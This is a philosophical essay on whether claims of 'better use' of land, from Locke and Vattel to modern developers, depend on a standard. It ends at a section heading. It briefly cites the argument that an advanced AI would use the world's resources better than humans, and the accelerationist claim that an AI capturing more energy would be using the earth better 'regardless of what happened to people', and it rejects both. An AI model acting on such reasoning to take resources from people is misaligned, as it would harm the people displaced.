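# Whether "better use" of land or resources means anything apart from a standard

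## What a claim of better use says

A claim of better use is a claim that one party would do more good with land or another resource than its current holder does. European writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries made such claims to defend the settlement of North America. Developers and governments still make them about farmland and forests, and some people now argue that an advanced AI would use the world's resources better than humans do. In all of these claims, "better" seems to need a standard, which is the respect in which someone compares two uses, such as income, food energy, welfare or sacred meaning. If it always does, then a claim of better use is only as strong as its standard. A standard that yields numbers is also a metric.

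A claim of better use can depend on a standard without all standards being equally good. A doctor needs some outcome to judge a treatment by, but nobody concludes that survival and the colour of the tablets are equally good outcomes. People who argue about land often miss this difference. Some dismiss a comparison as opinion because it used a standard, while others are sure it was more than opinion and conclude that it used no standard.

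### Locke's units

The best-known comparison of this kind is in chapter 5 of John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own part of an earth that God had given to everyone in common. He answered that people come to own land through labour, because whoever tills a field joins something of his own to it. To show that other people lose nothing by this, he made several numerical comparisons between cultivated English land and American land. His figures are in different units, although they read like successive estimates of one quantity.

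In section 37 of the Second Treatise, Locke compares uses of land by how much each acre provides for the support of human life. He says an enclosed and cultivated acre yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying in common, so a man who lives from ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones "may truly be said, to give ninety acres to mankind". He then raises the ratio to nearly a hundred to one, by asking whether a thousand acres of American woods give their inhabitants as many "conveniencies of life" as ten acres in Devonshire. He measured neither place, and his ratio relies on a picture of America as land without husbandry, although many peoples of eastern North America grew maize. The encloser also leaves ninety acres to others only if he wants no more than he did before. Locke himself explains a few pages later that once people use money, a man can sell what he cannot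 eat, and so has a reason to enclose far more than his family needs.

In section 41, Locke still compares conveniences, but per person instead of per acre. He writes that several American nations have less than a hundredth of the conveniences the English enjoy, and that a king there eats, lodges and dresses worse than an English day labourer. A thinly settled people can do badly per acre but well per person, and a crowded people can do the opposite. Locke thought the Americans were behind on both measures, so he never had to say which one mattered.

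In section 40, between these two passages, Locke estimates that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, or ninety-nine hundredths if one adds up all the expenses. This estimate divides the value of a product between labour and nature, and doesn't compare one use of land with another. To rank uses by it, one has to assume that the American acre has only nature's share, which means that nobody works on it. But Locke had already written, in section 30, that a deer belongs to the Indian who killed it because of the labour he spent on it. The division itself is also doubtful. Wheat needs both soil and ploughing, so if we credit each with whatever would be missing without it, each gets the whole crop. Adding up expenses avoids that result only because the soil's contribution isn't an expense.

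The largest ratio comes in section 43. Locke imagines two acres of the same natural fertility, one in England bearing twenty bushels of wheat and one in America. In a year, he writes, mankind receives a benefit worth £5 from the English acre and perhaps not a penny's worth from the other, if all the profit an Indian drew from it "were to be valued, and sold here". Five pounds was 1,200 pence, so the ratio is more than a thousand to one. Locke is now measuring use by price, and "here" makes it the price in England. Venison, medicinal plants or a good winter camp count only for what an English buyer would pay for them, however much they matter to the people who depend on them.

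A market standard depends on where the buyers are. Adam Smith observed in *Of the Produce of Land Which Always Affords Rent*, from *The Wealth of Nations*, that land near a town brings a higher rent than equally fertile land far away. Locke makes a similar point in section 48, where he asks what a man would give for ten thousand acres of excellent land, cultivated and stocked with cattle, in the middle of America with no hope of commerce. He answers that it would not be worth enclosing. By this standard, the tilled acre worth £5 in England is worth close to nothing where nobody can sell the crop, although the soil, the work and the food are the same.

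Locke's theory of money makes the difficulty worse. He argues in section 50 that gold and silver get their value only from people's consent, and in section 45 that great tracts of land still lie waste because their inhabitants have not joined the rest of mankind in agreeing to use money. So by his own account, he measures the Americans in section 43 in a unit they never agreed to. That doesn't make the £5 figure false, and an English grain merchant would want to know it, but it is a poor measure of what "Mankind" receives because it records only what English buyers would pay. The provisions in section 37 are a better measure, since everyone needs food and clothing whether or not they use money.

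### Counting people instead

Seventy years later the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel asked in *The Law of Nations* (1758) whether a European nation could lawfully settle part of a vast country where only a few wandering peoples lived. He answered that it could, and his standard was the number of people the land supports. He argued that if every nation lived by hunting, fishing and wild fruits, the earth could not support a tenth of the people then living. He concluded that a nation may not keep more land than it can settle and cultivate while Europeans are "too closely pent up at home".

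Vattel's standard, the number of people the land keeps alive, differs from both of Locke's counts. It ranks a valley that keeps a thousand people barely alive above one that keeps nine hundred in comfort, while Locke's count of conveniences per person would reverse the ranking. A second weakness is that Vattel's figure describes a world where everybody hunts. It is therefore a weak guide to whether one hunting people should give up its land when most others farm. The amount of food lost by hunting on that territory instead of farming it might be large or trivial, and one could find out only by measuring the territory.

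Locke and Vattel both thought that a better use had to be better in some respect, and both gave a reason for the standard they chose. Locke held that God gave the world to men for their benefit, and to the use of "the Industrious and Rational". Vattel held that the earth was designed to provide mankind with subsistence. If the earth has such a purpose, a use that serves it is better regardless of anyone's taste. A reader who does not accept the purpose can still accept the ratios, but needs some other reason to rank land by them.

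Showing that one could put land to better use does not by itself give one title to it. Locke denied that an Englishman could enclose an English common without the consent of his fellow commoners, even though his ten-to-one ratio between the yields of enclosed and common land applies there too. Vattel praised the Puritans and William Penn for buying land that his own argument allowed them to settle without buying. Similarly, Eric Claeys notes in *Locke Unlocked* (2012) that under American trespass law an owner can normally keep out an intruder who would put the land to a higher-value use.

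### The general form of the claim

Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, report that many philosophers treat a comparison as a relation with three places: A compared with B in respect of V. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls V the covering value, meaning the standard that a comparison must have, whether the speaker states it or only implies it. Disputes over land need two more places, because different people gain from different uses and land outlasts its users. The full claim is that use A is better than use B in respect of standard S, for some set of beings, over some period.

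Four of the historical claims fit the form, though they leave some of its places empty. Locke's figure for labour's share does not fit because it has no A and B.

| Claim | Uses compared | Standard | For whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke, section 37 | Cultivated acre and acre lying in common | Provisions or conveniences per acre | Mankind | Not stated |
| Locke, section 41 | English and American ways of using land | Conveniences per person | The members of each nation | Not stated |
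| Locke, section 43 | English wheat acre and American acre | Price in England | "Mankind", in effect English buyers | One year |
| Vattel, section 209 | The world farming and the world hunting | Number of people supported | Mankind | Not stated |

Soil surveyors routinely rate land for a particular use over time. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in its 1976 framework for land evaluation, defines highly suitable land as land without significant limits to the "sustained application of a given use". Under this scheme, land is always rated as suitable for a specific use, such as tea or grazing, and only if that use can be sustained. The FAO also warns that classifying land for one use alone may mislead, and recommends comparing at least one alternative, which can be the present use or no use.

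An invented case shows how much each part of a claim of better use matters. Three hundred people live in a valley, where they grow maize, fish the river, bury their dead on the hillside and sell a surplus worth $50,000 a year. A company would plant tobacco there and sell $400,000 worth a year for six years, until the soil was exhausted.

Tobacco is the better use by yearly income, earning eight times as much as the present use. The present use is better by food energy grown in the valley, because tobacco isn't food, and by sacred meaning, at least for the families whose graves are there. The two uses can't be ranked by welfare until someone specifies whose welfare counts. The villagers would lose nearly everything, but the people of a large province, whose clinics the tobacco tax would fund, might together gain more than the villagers lost.

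Changing the period can reverse even the clearest of these results. Over ten years the tobacco brings in $2.4 million and the village $500,000. Over a century the tobacco still brings in $2.4 million, but the village brings in $5 million. An economist would discount later income, and the answer would then depend on the discount rate. At 3 per cent a year the tobacco stays ahead over any period, while at 2 per cent the village eventually overtakes it.

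The company can reply that the money from tobacco buys maize. At $200 a tonne, one year's tobacco pays for 2,000 tonnes, far more than three hundred people eat. This is a fair reply, but it changes the standard from the food the valley grows to the food its owner could buy, and it leaves open who would eat that food. In many arguments about better use, the two sides seem to disagree about a fact when one of them has changed the standard.

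Four verdicts combine into one only if something connects the standards. Two uses are commensurable if both can be measured in the same units. They are comparable on a given standard if someone can rank them on it or state some other positive relation between them, with or without units. Uses can be comparable without a common scale. The villagers, for example, may rank their graves above any income from tobacco without putting a number on the difference. Philosophers use these words differently, and Andersson and Hsieh reserve "incommensurable" for a stronger case, in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good.

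They also set apart comparisons to which the standard does not apply, such as comparing the number four and the colour blue for tastiness. This distinction matters for Locke's penny because no market in London dealt in another people's burial grounds. A missing price is different from a low price, but Locke's method treats both as worth next to nothing.

### What "independent of a standard" could mean

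Someone who insists that a use of land is better full stop, whatever standard anyone holds, could mean any of three things:

1. The use is better with no standard at all.
2. The use is better by a privileged standard, one that is correct whether or not anyone accepts it.
3. The use is better on every standard.

Three questions about better use have to be answered in different ways. Whether anything can be better without a standard is a question about the word "better" and its grammar. Whether a privileged standard exists is a question for moral philosophy. Whether one use is better by every standard is partly a matter of proof and partly of measurement, and a person can settle it without taking a view on the other two.

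Locke and Vattel use "better use" in the second sense. Accepting their claims requires something like moral realism, the view that some value claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realism denies this. Realism alone doesn't settle which use of the valley is better. A realist still has to argue for a standard, such as income, welfare or the number of people fed, and may decide that several standards are correct and that they conflict. Ranking whole ways of life by one standard is a further step, and Immanuel Kant and his former student Johann Gottfried Herder quarrelled over it in the 1780s.

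Relativism about standards is the view that a standard is correct only for those who accept it. Jussi Suikkanen, in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, describes the moral version, on which there are no objectively correct moral standards and whether a moral claim is true depends in some way on the standards that a person or a community accepts. He retells a story from Herodotus in which the Greeks burned their dead fathers and a people called the Callatians ate theirs, both out of respect. Suikkanen points out that such differences do not prove relativism directly, and that the relativist has to show that hers is the best explanation of them. The realist's explanation is that some communities are mistaken, which many people find smug, especially when those who offer it always find the mistake in communities other than their own.

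Relativism has its own problems in a dispute over land. On its simplest version, the company is reporting its own standard when it says "tobacco is better", and the villagers are reporting theirs when they say "it is not". Both statements can be true, so the two sides are not disagreeing, which is hard to believe when they are fighting over a valley. Later versions try to repair this. Another objection matters more to anyone who hopes relativism will protect the people on the land. Suikkanen notes that, for a relativist, tolerance is right only for those whose own standards favour it. A community whose standards approve of seizing underused land would then be right to seize it, by the only standards that apply to that community. The villagers would have a better defence in a standard that binds the company whether or not the company accepts it.

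The third meaning avoids choosing a standard. One use dominates another if it is at least as good on every standard considered and better on at least one. Neither use of the valley dominates the other, since tobacco brings in more yearly income but leaves less food grown there. Suppose instead that a weed were cleared from the river at no cost to the village, so that the villagers caught and sold more fish while the fields and graves stayed as they were. This would be better on income and food, sacred meaning would be unchanged, and the villagers' welfare would probably rise, so clearing the weed would dominate the present use on those four standards. It would not dominate if we added the standard of a villager who wants the river to stay as her grandparents knew it, because clearing the weed would be worse by that standard.

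## Whether "better" needs a standard

If the company says that tobacco is simply the better use of the valley, without adding "for income" or "for the province", the villagers will understand it well enough to argue back. Philosophers disagree about whether the company has made a complete claim. Those who think it hasn't usually start from the word "good", because "better" is its comparative and requires whatever "good" requires.

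### "Good" and its noun

Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) divides adjectives into two sorts, predicative and attributive. "Red" is predicative, because a red book is a book and is red. "Big" is attributive. A big flea is a flea, but it isn't also simply big, because then it would be a big animal. Geach argues that "good" is always attributive. Two people can establish that a distant object is a red car if one sees that it is red and the other, who is colour-blind but has sharper eyes, sees that it is a car. They can't combine reports like this to establish that it is a good car, because neither can judge whether it is good without knowing what kind of thing it is.

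When "good" stands alone, the listener has to supply a noun that carries a standard. "Knife" carries one because knives are for cutting, but Geach thought that "event" does not. His example was the murder of Julius Caesar. It was a bad thing to happen to a living creature, a good fate for someone who hoped to be worshipped as a god, and could be a good or bad act by the murderers. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event.

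The noun in a claim of better use is "use", which is almost as uninformative as "event". Anyone who knows what pasture is for can tell good pasture from bad, and the same goes for a tobacco field or a burial ground. But someone who hears only "a good use of the hillside" doesn't know whether to judge it as pasture or as a burial ground.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, pointed out that the missing information need not come from a noun. Something can be good for use in making cheesecake, good for England or good for the tree in her backyard, and a person can be good at chess or morally good. She held only that anything good must be good in some such way. It makes no sense to ask whether St Francis or chocolate is better, as it would if both had a single property of goodness.

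In her view, St Francis's justice and kindness are the way in which he is good. They are not evidence of some further property, goodness, which chocolate also has because of its taste. She ruled out the reading that he and chocolate are good for different reasons.

### Comparisons and covering values

In her *Introduction* to a volume of essays on incommensurability, Chang argues that "better than" needs its third place, the covering value. She compares it to "greater than", which has nothing to do with value. One rod may be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it can't simply be greater. She treats the unqualified claim that philosophy is better than pushpin, an old children's game, in the same way. Philosophy may be better for gaining a kind of understanding and worse for relaxing or developing hand-eye coordination, and we don't fully understand the claim until we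 know which respect the speaker has in mind.

This requirement rules out little, because Chang lets almost anything serve as a covering value. Her examples include moral goodness, efficiency, cruelty and pleasingness to her grandmother. A covering value can also have several parts. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality, clarity of thought and insight. Someone who calls tobacco the better use "all things considered" may therefore have in mind a real covering value whose parts include income, food and graves. He still has to explain how the parts combine, and two people who accept the same parts may combine them differently.

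Things that seem impossible to compare are often easy to compare once someone names the covering value. Chang notes that oranges, proverbially incomparable with apples, are better than apples at preventing scurvy. But naming a covering value settles little if the other side doesn't care about it. The villagers can agree that tobacco is better for yearly income and still go on burying their dead on the hillside.

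### Good without qualification

The classic statement of the opposing view is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that goodness is a single property that all good things share and nobody can define in other terms. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being could ever see, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better if the beautiful world existed than if the filthy one did. If he was right, one state of a valley could be better than another without being better for anybody.

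A follower of Chang will answer that the beautiful world is better with respect to beauty. Moore would say that its beauty makes it good, but that its goodness is a further property. Thomson disagreed with him on this point in the case of St Francis. Comparing the two worlds can't settle the disagreement, because each side can easily describe them in its own terms.

Moore's view matters to ethics because a popular moral theory, consequentialism, seems to need it. Thomson defines consequentialism as the view that we ought to do something if and only if it would make the world better than any alternative would. She grants that this is very attractive, since it is hard to see how it could be all right to leave the world worse than we might have. But she objects that we have no way to say which events make a world better. If pleasure does, a man who enjoys someone else's pain is improving the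 world. Survival raises a similar problem. In one of her cases, Alfred shoots at Bertha and misses. Bertha's survival looks like a good event until we learn that she was villainously trying to kill Alfred and now succeeds. We can say whom each of these events was good or bad for, and according to Thomson there is no further question whether it was just plain good.

Her examples don't quite prove this. A consequentialist can reply that Bertha's survival was good in itself but had a terrible effect, which is a familiar combination. The cases show problems with short lists of good events, but a theory can be hard to apply without being meaningless.

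Rach Cosker-Rowland's *In defence of good simpliciter* (2015) makes the fullest case for the other side. "Simpliciter" is Latin for "without qualification", and Cosker-Rowland takes "pleasure is good simpliciter" to mean that pleasure is desirable for its own sake. People certainly seem to argue about what is good in this sense. Some retributivists hold that punishing a murderer is good even if it deters, reforms and benefits nobody. Some democrats value democracy beyond its effects on individuals. Both groups may be wrong, but if Geach and Thomson are right, their claims are either meaningless or about something else, and they aren't having the debates they think they are. Ordinary speakers seem to use the idea too. "It's good that the Nazis lost the war" doesn't seem to mean the same as "the Nazis' loss was good for a lot of people".

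Geach and Thomson can object that this makes "good" ambiguous, like "bank". Cosker-Rowland replies that the different senses share a connection with reasons. Anyone who has reason to want a knife has reason to want a good one, and what is good for a person gives reasons to those who care about that person. What is good simpliciter gives everyone a reason to respond to it positively, for example by protecting it or hoping that it lasts. Cosker-Rowland thinks we would have reason to hope that a rainforest survives even if its survival would benefit only one evil man, whom nobody cares about. Many readers will agree, though some may be thinking of the animals, in which case the forest is also good for them.

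Thomson also complained that we have no idea how to find out whether something is good simpliciter, whereas we know roughly what to look for in a good tennis player. Cosker-Rowland answers that people disagree at least as much about what makes a good person or a good film, and that those who believe in goodness simpliciter propose standards for it. Some say a good thing has to produce more than average pleasure, and others that everyone with full information would desire it for its own sake.

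This answer may be right, but it changes what the company could mean by "simply better". Cosker-Rowland describes goodness simpliciter as a sense of "good" that isn't relative to a standard, but things must still meet a standard to have it. Unlike other standards, this one would give reasons to everybody, whatever they wanted or had agreed to. In the terms used for the valley, it is a privileged standard. Moore's defenders can hold that one use of land is better than another whether or not anyone thinks so, but they still need to say what makes it better.

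Later writers have mostly narrowed the dispute. *Simply Good* (2018) defends *Principia Ethica*, conceding that the generic goodness Thomson attacks is incoherent but denying that Moore relied on it. *Who needs 'just plain' goodness* recommends that moral philosophers drop goodness simpliciter and study good states of affairs instead, which supplies the noun that Geach said "good" needs. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) points out that an argument much like Thomson's would also eliminate pure obligation, and concludes that semantics neither rules out pure goodness nor guarantees it. That seems right. Given the grammar of "good", the villagers can fairly ask "better in what way?", but it doesn't follow that all answers are equally good.

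### From "needs a standard" to "no standard is correct"

Many people draw that conclusion, or the related one that no standard is correct, but Chang draws neither. She allows that some value might be privileged, so that being simply better might amount to, for example, bringing about the happiness of the greatest number. A comparison by that value would still have three places, two for the things compared and one for the value, but the same value would always fill the third.

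Geach argued that "good" has to be understood together with the noun it describes, but he denied that it depends on taste. He compared it with "the square of". There is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, someone who cares nothing for cricket can learn what makes a good batting wicket and be right or wrong about a particular one.

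A standard can also be wrong for a purpose. Chang imagines a judge who must give first prize in a piano competition to either Anastice or Beatrice, and who defends choosing Anastice by saying that she played his favourite Chopin. Beatrice can rightly complain, because the prize is for musical talent. The competition's rules set that standard, but nobody has set one for the valley, so the company and the villagers can't settle their dispute by consulting rules.

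Concluding from this that no standard for the valley is correct requires a further premise about what would make a standard correct. Philosophers have argued over such a premise while discussing "ought". Their usual example is Gyges, who in Plato's story has a ring that makes him invisible and can murder the king, marry the queen and take the throne. Morally, he ought not to, but if he would get away with it and enjoy a long and splendid reign, then from the standpoint of self-interest he ought to. It is natural to ask what he ought to do full stop, or "simpliciter", as philosophers say.

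David Copp has argued that no standard could outrank both morality and self-interest. Derek Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, presents the argument as a dilemma. Let S be the standard that supposedly outranks them. The claim that S outranks them is itself an assessment, so it must rely on some standard, R. If R is S, then S comes first only by its own test, which is unimpressive because morality and self-interest also come first by their own tests. If R is a different standard with the authority to settle the matter, then R is the highest standard and S isn't.

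The argument depends on the premise that a standard has final authority only if some standard with authority of its own confers it. It would also follow that no standard for the valley can be correct, but only if correctness has to be conferred in the same way.

There are good reasons to doubt this premise. Owen McLeod (2001) defends a "just plain 'ought'" that belongs to no particular framework. According to Baker, McLeod replies to Copp that S might be supreme without anything making it so, and Baker accepts that this answers Copp. Those who believe in irreducible facts about reasons already accept some facts that have no further explanation, so accepting one more is a small addition. Those who think that value reduces to natural facts can say that some natural fact, rather than another standard, makes S supreme.

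If a standard had to be certified from outside to be correct, no standard of evidence would be correct either. People who trust observation and people who trust astrology each have a standard of evidence that does well by its own test, yet few of us conclude that neither standard is correct. A sceptic could accept that conclusion too, but then he would have no correct standard of evidence by which to recommend his argument to anyone else.

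Other sceptics try to avoid relying on Copp's premise. Evan Tiffany, whose position Baker also describes, argues that we cite many kinds of reason, from law and etiquette to beauty and our own future interests, and that every way of weighing them against each other will be arbitrary from some other point of view. A person can still favour morality, just as a fan can support the Canucks over the Maple Leafs without supposing that some deep truth makes them the right team to support. But Tiffany admits that this arbitrariness doesn't follow logically from there being many kinds of reason. He thinks it is the most natural conclusion, but it is natural only to someone who already doubts that any weighing could be better founded than the rest.

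Baker's own complaint is about meaning. Defenders say that the ought simpliciter "trumps" or "overrides" the others, which he considers metaphors from card games and political power. If they mean that we ought to obey this ought, he asks which "ought" that is. If they mean that it moves us to act, he replies that a strong desire would also do that. He grants that one account escapes the dilemma, but rejects it because of the moral commitments it would bring. James Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, replies that only a judgement about what one ought simpliciter to do commits a person to acting. Gyges can agree that self-interest favours murder without committing himself to murder, just as the company can agree that tobacco is worse by the standard of sacred meaning without committing itself to leave. Brown adds, as Chang does about "better", that an ought simpliciter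 may well be relative to a standard, provided the standard has authority over what to do.

Even if the sceptics are right that no standard has such authority, it doesn't follow that all standards are equally good. "Equally good" is also a comparison, and Chang counts "as valuable as" among the relations that presuppose a covering value. Anyone who says that income and sacred meaning are equally good standards for the valley has to say in what respect they are equal. The sceptic should conclude that standards can't be ranked, even as equals, without some further standard. People who have decided that all values are subjective often then treat income as the neutral standard. But if no standard is correct, income isn't either, so it can't decide the matter in the company's favour by default.

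### God's command to cultivate

A privileged standard may exist, but its supporters have to say what it is. The oldest candidate in disputes over land is God's command in Genesis that the first humans replenish the earth and subdue it. Locke, in section 32 of the *Second Treatise*, took this as an instruction to improve the earth "for the benefit of life".

Anyone can check what the text says, but using it to judge the valley also requires assuming that God exists and gave the command, that the command binds people who never heard of it, and that it favours ploughing over other ways of living on the land. The last assumption is doubtful even for believers. In Genesis, a few chapters after God tells humans to subdue the earth, he prefers the offering of Abel, who kept sheep, to that of Cain, who tilled the ground. In Leviticus, he orders the Israelites to leave their fields unsown every seventh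 year.

Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a deeper difficulty. If cultivation is good only because God commands it, then leaving the whole earth wild would have been just as good had God commanded that. If God commands it because it is good, then something else makes it good, and that is the standard we want. The best reply comes from Thomas Aquinas. *Aquinas on Being, Goodness, and Divine Simplicity* explains his view that God alone is good through his own essence, and so is goodness itself. On this view, God's commands are neither arbitrary nor subject to a higher rule. But we still can't tell from this reply which use of a particular hillside is good. Locke said that subduing the earth was for the benefit of life, so his theological standard depends at that point on a standard of welfare.

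### Human welfare

Welfare is the standard most people propose first, and it is much harder to dismiss than the others. A standard for land use that ignores whether the people of the valley starve is not a serious rival. The best reply to the claim that welfare is just one more taste is that nearly everyone who argues about land, on any side, eventually appeals to it.

To get a ranking, however, one must also assume that only welfare counts, that only human welfare counts, and that a large enough gain to some people makes up for a loss to others. Cosker-Rowland's rainforest example challenges the first assumption. Including the welfare of the deer in the woods could change many rankings, and leaving it out needs a separate argument.

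Welfare comes closest to justifying the taking of land when we add up gains and losses. Thomson considers the proposal that one event is better than another if it is "more better for more", which depends on how many people it is good or bad for, and how much. Suppose I would profit greatly by making you suffer a minor loss, and my act would affect nobody else. If we ought to do whatever is better in this sense, I ought to make you suffer the loss. Thomson thinks this can't be right, and that my gaining more than you would lose doesn't by itself even count in favour of my doing it. Many claims of better use rest only on the fact that one party would gain more than another would lose.

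A defender of welfare can answer, as Locke did about the English commons, that a better use doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. The defender might instead say that taking advantage of someone is a bad event in itself, as Thomson allows a consequentialist to say, but then welfare is no longer the only standard. So there is a strong case for welfare as one correct standard, but a much weaker one for ranking every use of land by total human welfare, because that relies on premises that many people who care about welfare reject.

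### Evolutionary success

Some people hope to find a standard in biology that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Francis Heylighen, 2026) traces "good" and "bad" to the fact that living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, so some things help them and others threaten them. A river does nothing about running dry, but a thirsty animal will travel far to find water, and a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper. Natural selection has also given organisms quick reactions that substitute for selection through survival or death. An animal that spits out a berry because it tastes bitter avoids poison that would have killed it.

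Heylighen uses fitness to explain where values come from, not to rank uses of land. Ranking them by fitness would require the further premise that we ought to serve whatever gave rise to our values, which is hard to believe. Bitterness began as a warning, but a person who enjoys black coffee isn't making a mistake about value, and neither is a couple who decide not to have children. The standard also has to specify whose success counts. Success for the tobacco plant isn't success for the caterpillars that eat it or for the villagers whose maize it replaces.

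The appeal to fitness has a worse defect when applied to whole peoples. If the fitter people are whoever ends up with the land and more descendants, then any people that succeeds in taking land counts as fitter. The claim to be fitter can't justify the taking in advance, and afterwards it means only that the taking succeeded.

The strongest argument for evolutionary success as the standard is that every other good depends on someone being alive to enjoy it. A use that destroys the people who live by it ends whatever they valued, and crops that exhaust the soil in six years look bad by this standard. But this argument makes survival only a minimum, which a great many uses of the valley would meet. Heylighen's own discussion of choice suggests that survival settles little beyond that. Someone comparing goods by 24 criteria, such as safety, elegance and sustainability, has no objective way to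 weight them, even though the capacity to value anything evolved.

### Energy capture

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, looks for its standard in physics. Its founders, the best known of whom is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argue that matter under a flow of energy tends to organise itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. They see life, intelligence and economic growth as results of this tendency, and conclude that civilisation should follow it by growing and using more energy. They also say they have no special loyalty to biological life. By this standard, an AI that captured more energy than humanity would be making better use of the earth, regardless of what happened to people.

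Energy has one clear advantage as a standard, because we can express every use of land in watts, from a maize field to a power station. This common unit is less of an advantage than it looks, because people can rank things without one, as Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Having the unit also doesn't show that the ranking matters. Crops typically store around one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, and solar panels convert around a fifth of it into electricity. If we judge by energy captured, the best use of the valley is to cover all of it with solar panels, including the fields and graves.

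Even if the physics is right, it describes only what matter tends to do. The verdict also needs the premise that we ought to promote that tendency. We don't accept this premise for other tendencies. Stones tend to roll downhill, for example, but nobody has a duty to push them. If the growth of energy use is inevitable, it doesn't need our help, and if it isn't, we still need a reason to promote it. A hurricane releases heat many times faster than all the world's power stations generate electricity, but nobody thinks it puts the sea to good use. Heylighen also counts hurricanes and flames among the structures that exist by dissipating energy, but he finds the beginnings of good and bad only in organisms, which have to keep themselves going.

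An accelerationist's best reply appeals to the uses of energy rather than the tendencies of matter. Energy pumps water, makes fertiliser, heats hospitals and might one day deflect an asteroid, so a society with more of it can do more of almost anything its members value. This is a good reason to want energy, but it makes energy a means, whose worth depends on what people or other beings do with it, and the villagers could reasonably ask who would get the electricity.

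## Whether whole ways of life can be ranked

Claims about land easily become claims about people. Locke went from comparing acres to comparing an American king with an English day labourer, and Vattel judged whole peoples by how they got their food. Anyone who objects can argue that a better way of life gives no right to another people's land, or that nobody can rank ways of life. European critics of empire made both arguments in the late eighteenth century and didn't always distinguish them.

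### Kant, Herder and Diderot

Kant, in *The Philosophy of Law*, the English version of his Doctrine of Right (1797), defends the hunter's right to his land without claiming that hunting is a good way to live. In section 15 he asks whether neighbouring peoples may resist each other over how to use land, as when hunters face herders or farmers. He answers that they may, because a people may live on its land as it chooses, as long as it stays within its borders. He also denies, against Locke, that anyone must cultivate land to acquire it. He then considers an argument very like Vattel's, that without colonies great stretches of the earth would have remained empty of civilised people, defeating the purpose of creation. He rejects it as a cover for injustice, since it would permit any means to a good end.

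These arguments would protect the hunters even if farming were the better life, and Kant did think some ways of life much better than others. In his 1785 review of Herder's *Ideas for a Philosophy of the History of Humankind*, he asked why the contented people of Tahiti should exist at all if they were going to spend thousands of centuries in peaceful idleness, and suggested that happy sheep and cattle might have done just as well. His standard was the development of human abilities, which a contented people may leave unused. In a 1788 essay he went much further and put American Indians at the bottom of a ranking of races, calling them incapable of culture. Pauline Kleingeld argues that he gave up this ranking in the 1790s. Section 15 would hold either way, because it bases a people's right to its land on possession, not merit.

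Herder came closer to denying that anyone can rank peoples. In *This Too a Philosophy of History* (1774), he wrote that each nation has its centre of happiness within itself, as every sphere has its centre of gravity. He was attacking historians who treated earlier and distant peoples as steps on the way to eighteenth-century Europe. He complained, for instance, that Johann Winckelmann, the leading historian of ancient art, had judged Egyptian works by a Greek standard.

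Herder's comparison with spheres proves less than he wanted. Two balls each have their own centre of gravity, but one can still be heavier. Nations may find happiness in different things, and some may still find more of it than others. Herder himself ranked nations. In the *Ideas* he described China as an embalmed mummy, wrapped in silk and painted with hieroglyphs, and he judged all peoples by an ideal of reason and fairness that he called *Humanität*.

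In his *Supplement to Bougainville's Voyage*, the French philosopher Denis Diderot invented an old Tahitian who asks the departing French what they would think if a Tahitian landed in France and carved on a stone that the country belonged to Tahiti. In the parts he wrote of the Abbé Raynal's history of European trade and settlement, Diderot allowed newcomers to take only land that nobody occupied. He kept some of Locke's theory, in that they could make such land their own by working it. He also ranked ways of life, guessing in his notes against the philosopher Helvétius that people would be happiest somewhere between savage and civilised life, and nearer to the savage end than Europeans imagined.

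Muthu (2003), in *Enlightenment against Empire*, argues that the three men belong together, although historians usually classify them under rationalism, nationalism and materialism. He reads them as combining a belief in the equal dignity of all human beings with the view that the customs of different peoples are partly incommensurable, a position that doesn't fit the usual choice between universalism and relativism. Muthu also explains why belief in a shared humanity had not previously been enough to challenge empire. Vattel and other theorists of natural right, as well as admirers of the "noble savage", had treated American Indians as purely natural human beings. This made them fully human but gave them almost no standing against an empire, because people who merely live in nature have no institutions or settled practices for an invader to respect. The critics of empire had to see hunting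 and herding as things people learn, plan and pass on.

Muthu's word "partly" matters because all three men freely ranked societies. They agreed that Europeans had no right to take occupied land, but they agreed much less firmly that European life was no better. Kant is the clearest case, since he could look down on a people and still deny that anyone had a right to take its land.

### Lives that seem too different to compare

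Johann Gottfried Herder's thought survives in the common view that some ways of life are too different to rank. Herders move with their animals and know a large country well. Farmers have permanent houses, fuller barns, and trees their grandparents planted. There seems to be no common basis for comparing the two.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that difference alone can't prevent a comparison. Some people say that nobody can compare Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, because music is so unlike painting. Chang imagines a very bad painter, Talentlessi. Whatever creativity he has is of the same sort as Michelangelo's, so it is just as unlike Mozart's. But Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi. Chang calls this a nominal-notable comparison, because it compares a very poor example of a value with an outstanding one.

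We can compare ways of life in the same way, using how well people live as the standard. Suppose a farming family is healthy, safe and respected by its neighbours. A herding family has lost its animals to disease and buried two children in one winter, and now works for a moneylender who beats them. The goods of herding are still unlike the goods of farming, but the herding family is clearly worse off. If we swap the families' fortunes, the farmers are worse off. So a wretched life in one culture can be worse than a flourishing life in another, however different the cultures are.

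The herders would surely agree that their lives are wretched, because hunger, beatings and dead children are misfortunes to them too. This answers a follower of Herder who objects that we have judged them by our own standard. It is harder to judge cases in which people accept something that outsiders find wretched, such as the seclusion of widows. Nominal-notable comparisons don't help there, because they start from agreement that one of the lives is a very poor example.

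The argument is also about how well people live, and ranking their cultures takes a further step. Herding does not require borrowing from a moneylender, and herders often live badly because somebody has taken their pasture. To rank herding below farming, one would have to show that herding itself causes herders to live badly.

### Two good lives and a small gain

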